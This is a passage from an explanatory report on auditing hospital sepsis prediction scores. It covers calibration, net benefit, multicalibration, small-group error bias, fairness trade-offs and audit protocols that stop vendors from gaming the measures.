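At thresholds of 10% and 20%, Score C's inflated risks do patients no harm, because C flags the same 100 patients as Score A. At 3%, C flags all 1,000. Staff then check 900 more patients than with A and find 15 more cases. That is 59 false alarms for each extra case, while a 3% threshold implies accepting only about 32. At 30%, C flags 100 patients whose real risk is 25%, which is below the threshold, so the hospital would do better without the score.

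Miscalibration therefore does harm only when the threshold lies between a patient's predicted risk and their real risk. For Score C, that means thresholds between 1.67% and 5% or between 25% and 50%. Lost information does harm over a wider range of thresholds. Score D does worse than Score A at thresholds of 3%, 10% and 20%, and recalibrating it would not help.

A vendor that knows the threshold in advance can neglect accuracy at every other level of risk. Van Calster and colleagues simulated this with a 10% threshold. They divided all true risks below 10% by ten and pushed those above it towards 100%, so that a true risk of 12% became 91%. The net benefit at 10% stayed at 0.231, although the Brier score rose from 0.177 to 0.442. A decision curve makes this distortion visible, provided that the vendor doesn't choose the range of thresholds. The vendor of Score C, for example, would have an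 incentive to report only 10% to 20%.

Clinicians also disagree about thresholds, because the harm of a false alarm depends on the patient, the treatment and the hospital. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of 5% to 40%. Riley and colleagues advise researchers to consult patient groups as well as clinical experts. These conversations are the main extra work the method requires. One range may not suit all patients. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) found that a model of prolonged opioid use became useful only at much higher thresholds in high-risk groups, around 50% for patients already exposed to opioids. When most people in a group are at high risk, it is hard for a model to do better at low thresholds than simply treating everyone.

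### Thresholds set by staffing

Many hospitals set the alert threshold according to how many patients their nurses can check, but the net benefit formula also uses that threshold to weigh false alarms. Suppose a hospital would like to check everyone with a risk of at least 3% but has staff for only 100 patients, so it raises Score A's threshold to 10%. The formula then counts a false alarm as one-ninth of a case, although the hospital values it at about one thirty-second, and the net benefit is 0.0167 instead of 0.0227. The auditor should base the weight on the harm of a false alarm and the number of flagged patients on staffing.

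When staffing limits how many patients can be checked, only the ranking matters. If nurses can check 100 of the 1,000 patients, they find 25 cases with Score A and 25 with Score C. With Score D, they have to pick 100 of the 200 patients who share the top prediction, and find 13 on average. With Score B, they find four. An audit for such a hospital could count the cases among the patients whom staff have time to see. This would give a vendor reason to improve its ranking but not to correct its percentages.

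Net benefit also counts every flagged case as useful. At Ochsner Health, when nurses confirmed signs of sepsis after an alert, most of the patients were already receiving appropriate care. An auditor can partly allow for this by counting only cases that the score flagged before the first treatment order.

### Calibration in many groups at once

In 2018, computer scientists proposed a stricter form of calibration called multicalibration. The auditor lists many groups of patients, and a score passes if, for every group and every band of predicted risk, the average prediction is within a small tolerance of the observed rate. Software can also repair a score by finding a group and band where the gap is too large, shifting those predictions by the size of the gap, and repeating until no gap is too large.

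Suppose the 100 high-risk patients in the example are the ones with low blood pressure, and the auditor checks calibration for them as a group. Score B fails because it gives them a 4% risk when 25% develop sepsis. To pass, it would have to give them 25% and everyone else 1.67%, which are Score A's estimates. Score D also fails, because it gives them 13%.

More generally, a calibrated score that matches the average in every group must vary at least as much as the groups' event rates do. If the groups don't overlap, and group g has n_g of the N patients and an event rate of o_g, then

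resolution ≥ Σ (n_g / N) × (o_g − ȳ)²

Calibration within listed groups is the only calibration requirement here that forces a vendor to use information, and how much it requires depends on which groups are listed. With the three age bands in the Boston data, a vendor could pass by predicting sepsis from age alone. To catch a blunted score, the list would have to include groups defined by clinical signs such as blood pressure, lactate and oxygen use, which a vendor could leave out if it wrote the list itself.

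Tests on real patients have mostly used demographic groups, because their aim was fairness. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (2021), Barda, Yona and colleagues adapted a repair algorithm for two established tools, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026), they used records of more than a million patients for each tool, from the Israeli health organisation Clalit. They combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history into groups of at least 5,000 people, and tested the repaired scores on the 30% of patients whose records the algorithm had not used. The variance between groups in average calibration fell by about 99% for the cardiovascular tool and about 95% for the fracture tool.

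The AUROCs hardly changed, which suggests that the original tools already used most of the predictive information in membership of these groups. The test therefore shows that group errors are easy to repair, but not that the method would expose a score that a vendor had made less informative.

The repair also seems to work when the patient population changes. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) tested a looser version, which corrects only each group's average prediction, on patients from other places and periods and on a population changed by migration (*Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*). The average group error still fell by 71.8%.

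*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested multicalibration on a task closer to sepsis alerts, predicting which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. The study used 160,016 visits to a Boston hospital for adults and 22,222 to a children's hospital. At the adult hospital, the mean ECE across groups defined by both ethnicity and gender was 0.083 without correction, 0.074 after correcting for ethnicity and gender separately, and 0.065 after correcting for their combinations. At the children's hospital, the figures were 0.111, 0.086 and 0.080. The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original.

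### Small groups look worse than they are

The algorithm that Lett and colleagues used aimed for a gap of at most 0.01, far below the errors they measured on new patients. Some of the remaining error is probably due to chance. American Indian and Alaska Native men made up 0.1% of the adult visits, so each test set contained about 80 of their visits. With a group that small and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an expected calibration error (ECE) of around 0.1. The measured ECE for these men after the combined correction was 0.097.

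Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) explain in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* that ECE and the integrated calibration index count chance errors in either direction as miscalibration, and these errors are larger in small groups. For a perfectly calibrated score, the average apparent error is about 0.8 times the standard error of the observed rate. With a 4% risk, that is 1.1 percentage points in a group of 200 patients and 0.11 in a group of 20,000. An auditor comparing the two groups would conclude that the score was ten times worse for the smaller one, although it was perfectly calibrated for both.

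The paper offers four corrections. The one that removed the most bias shrinks the whole curve of errors until the remaining error, combined with chance, would on average produce the observed error. If the observed error is no larger than chance alone would produce, the corrected error is zero. The method needs only the calibration curve and its standard errors, which ordinary statistical software supplies. It can slightly reduce accuracy when there is little bias to remove.

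Better statistics can't make up for having too few patients, though. At a 4% sepsis rate, Barda's minimum of 5,000 people per group would be about enough for a calibration curve. Two sexes, three age bands and four ethnic categories make 24 groups, which would require 120,000 stays even if the groups were the same size. Among the 198,494 encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied, the multiracial and other category had only 36 sepsis cases. A small hospital would have to pool its data with other hospitals or audit only a few broad groups.

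### Calibration against equal error rates

Some fairness audits also want a score to make the same errors in every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that this generally conflicts with calibration. Let ρ be a group's event rate, x the average prediction for its patients without the event, and y the average for those with it. If the score is calibrated within the group, its predictions add up to the number of cases:

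(1 − ρ)x + ρy = ρ

Equal treatment in this sense requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the groups' event rates differ, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about tools that predict reoffending. The same conflict affects alerts. Suppose sepsis occurs in 2% of younger patients and 8% of older ones, and the alerts catch 60% of cases with a PPV of 20% in both groups. The false alarm rate among patients without sepsis must then be 4.9% for the younger group and 20.9% for the older one.

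An audit can't demand both group calibration and equal error rates, so someone has to choose. Lett and colleagues left the choice open and tested each goal separately. For missed cases, they lowered the highest miss rate in any group instead of equalising the rates, because a vendor can equalise them by making the score worse for the groups it serves best. That is a good reason to use group calibration as the test for a risk score and to report the error rates alongside it.

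### The 2025 guidance on measures

In December 2025, Van Calster's group published guidance in *The Lancet Digital Health* titled *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. It assesses 32 measures on whether they are proper and whether they measure either statistical performance or the value of decisions without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and F1 meets neither.

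| Verdict | Measures |
|---|---|
| Essential | AUROC; calibration plot; net benefit with a decision curve; distribution of predicted risks for patients with and without the event |
| Acceptable, not essential | O:E; calibration intercept and slope; ECE; integrated calibration index; Brier and scaled Brier scores; PPV reported with its negative counterpart |
| Inadvisable | Accuracy, F1, the Youden index and similar summaries at one threshold; area under the precision-recall curve; average absolute difference between prediction and outcome |

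The precision-recall curve plots PPV against the share of cases caught, and many researchers prefer it to AUROC when events are rare. Van Calster and colleagues object that it ignores patients the score correctly does not flag. They also reject thresholds that maximise the Youden index, which adds sensitivity and specificity as if a missed case and a false alarm mattered equally. Dutta and colleagues used both the precision-recall curve and the Youden index in 2026. Their balanced threshold of 9 flagged 8.7 patients for every true case, and the calculation did not consider whether finding that case justified the false alarms.

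The guidance rates ECE as strictly proper, but Hartline and colleagues proved that a constant forecast can score better than the true risks. The guidance's simulation tested ten altered versions of a correct model, none of which gave every patient the average risk. Giving everyone the average would have had an expected ECE of about 0.012 if the auditor put all the patients in one bin, compared with 0.033 for the correct model. The practical advice still holds because the guidance recommends the plot over ECE.

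An audit of the four essential items would catch Score B immediately but pass Score D. Only a comparison with a better score shows what Score D lacks. The guidance stresses testing competing models on the same patients, and says that no AUROC is high enough by itself to call a model useful.

A hospital without a second vendor could train a simple model on its own records, using perhaps age, vital signs and a few laboratory results, and compare it with the product. If the simple model had a higher skill or net benefit on new patients, the vendor would be wasting information, whether deliberately or not. This comparison would catch Score D, which a minimum AUROC doesn't. It takes some analysts' time, and a vendor could object that the simple model has an advantage because it was trained on the same hospital's patients.

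### Rules for running the audit

Even a good measure can make a score look better than it is if the auditor chooses the outcome after seeing the results. A written protocol should name the definition of sepsis, the unit of analysis (stays or single predictions), the time window, the exclusions, the thresholds and the patient groups before anyone compares scores with outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing protocols in advance to prevent "performance hacking". Writing a protocol takes little work, and Riley and colleagues' free software calculates the sample size with one line of code. But the auditor could still write a lenient protocol, so hospitals buying the same product would benefit from agreeing on a shared one.

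Dutta and colleagues' silent run met several of these conditions. They calculated the sample size, used predefined thresholds and kept the model unchanged throughout. But the audit came from the same health system that had trained the model.

An independent auditor would remove that conflict. The auditor could be a university, another health system or an accreditor, but giving it access to patient records would take legal work and money. Much of the benefit would be lost if the vendor chose and paid the auditor. A cheaper option is to give the job to hospital analysts who had no part in training or buying the score.

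The hospital should also withhold the audit outcomes from anyone who can change the predictions, including its own modelling team if the model is trained locally, so that nobody can offset earlier errors with later forecasts. Vendors and modellers need outcomes to improve a score, so the hospital can release those from an older period for training and recalibration and hold back newer ones for the test. Once alerts are live, a randomly chosen holdout set with hidden scores would make the test cleaner.

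Finally, the hospital should publish the results, including bad ones. For a score from 0 to 100, one table could list how many patients received each value and how many of them had the event. From those 101 rows, anyone could calculate the AUROC, draw the calibration plot, recalibrate the score and work out its net benefit at any threshold. The hospital might have to merge rows with very few patients to protect privacy, and it would need a separate table for each patient group.
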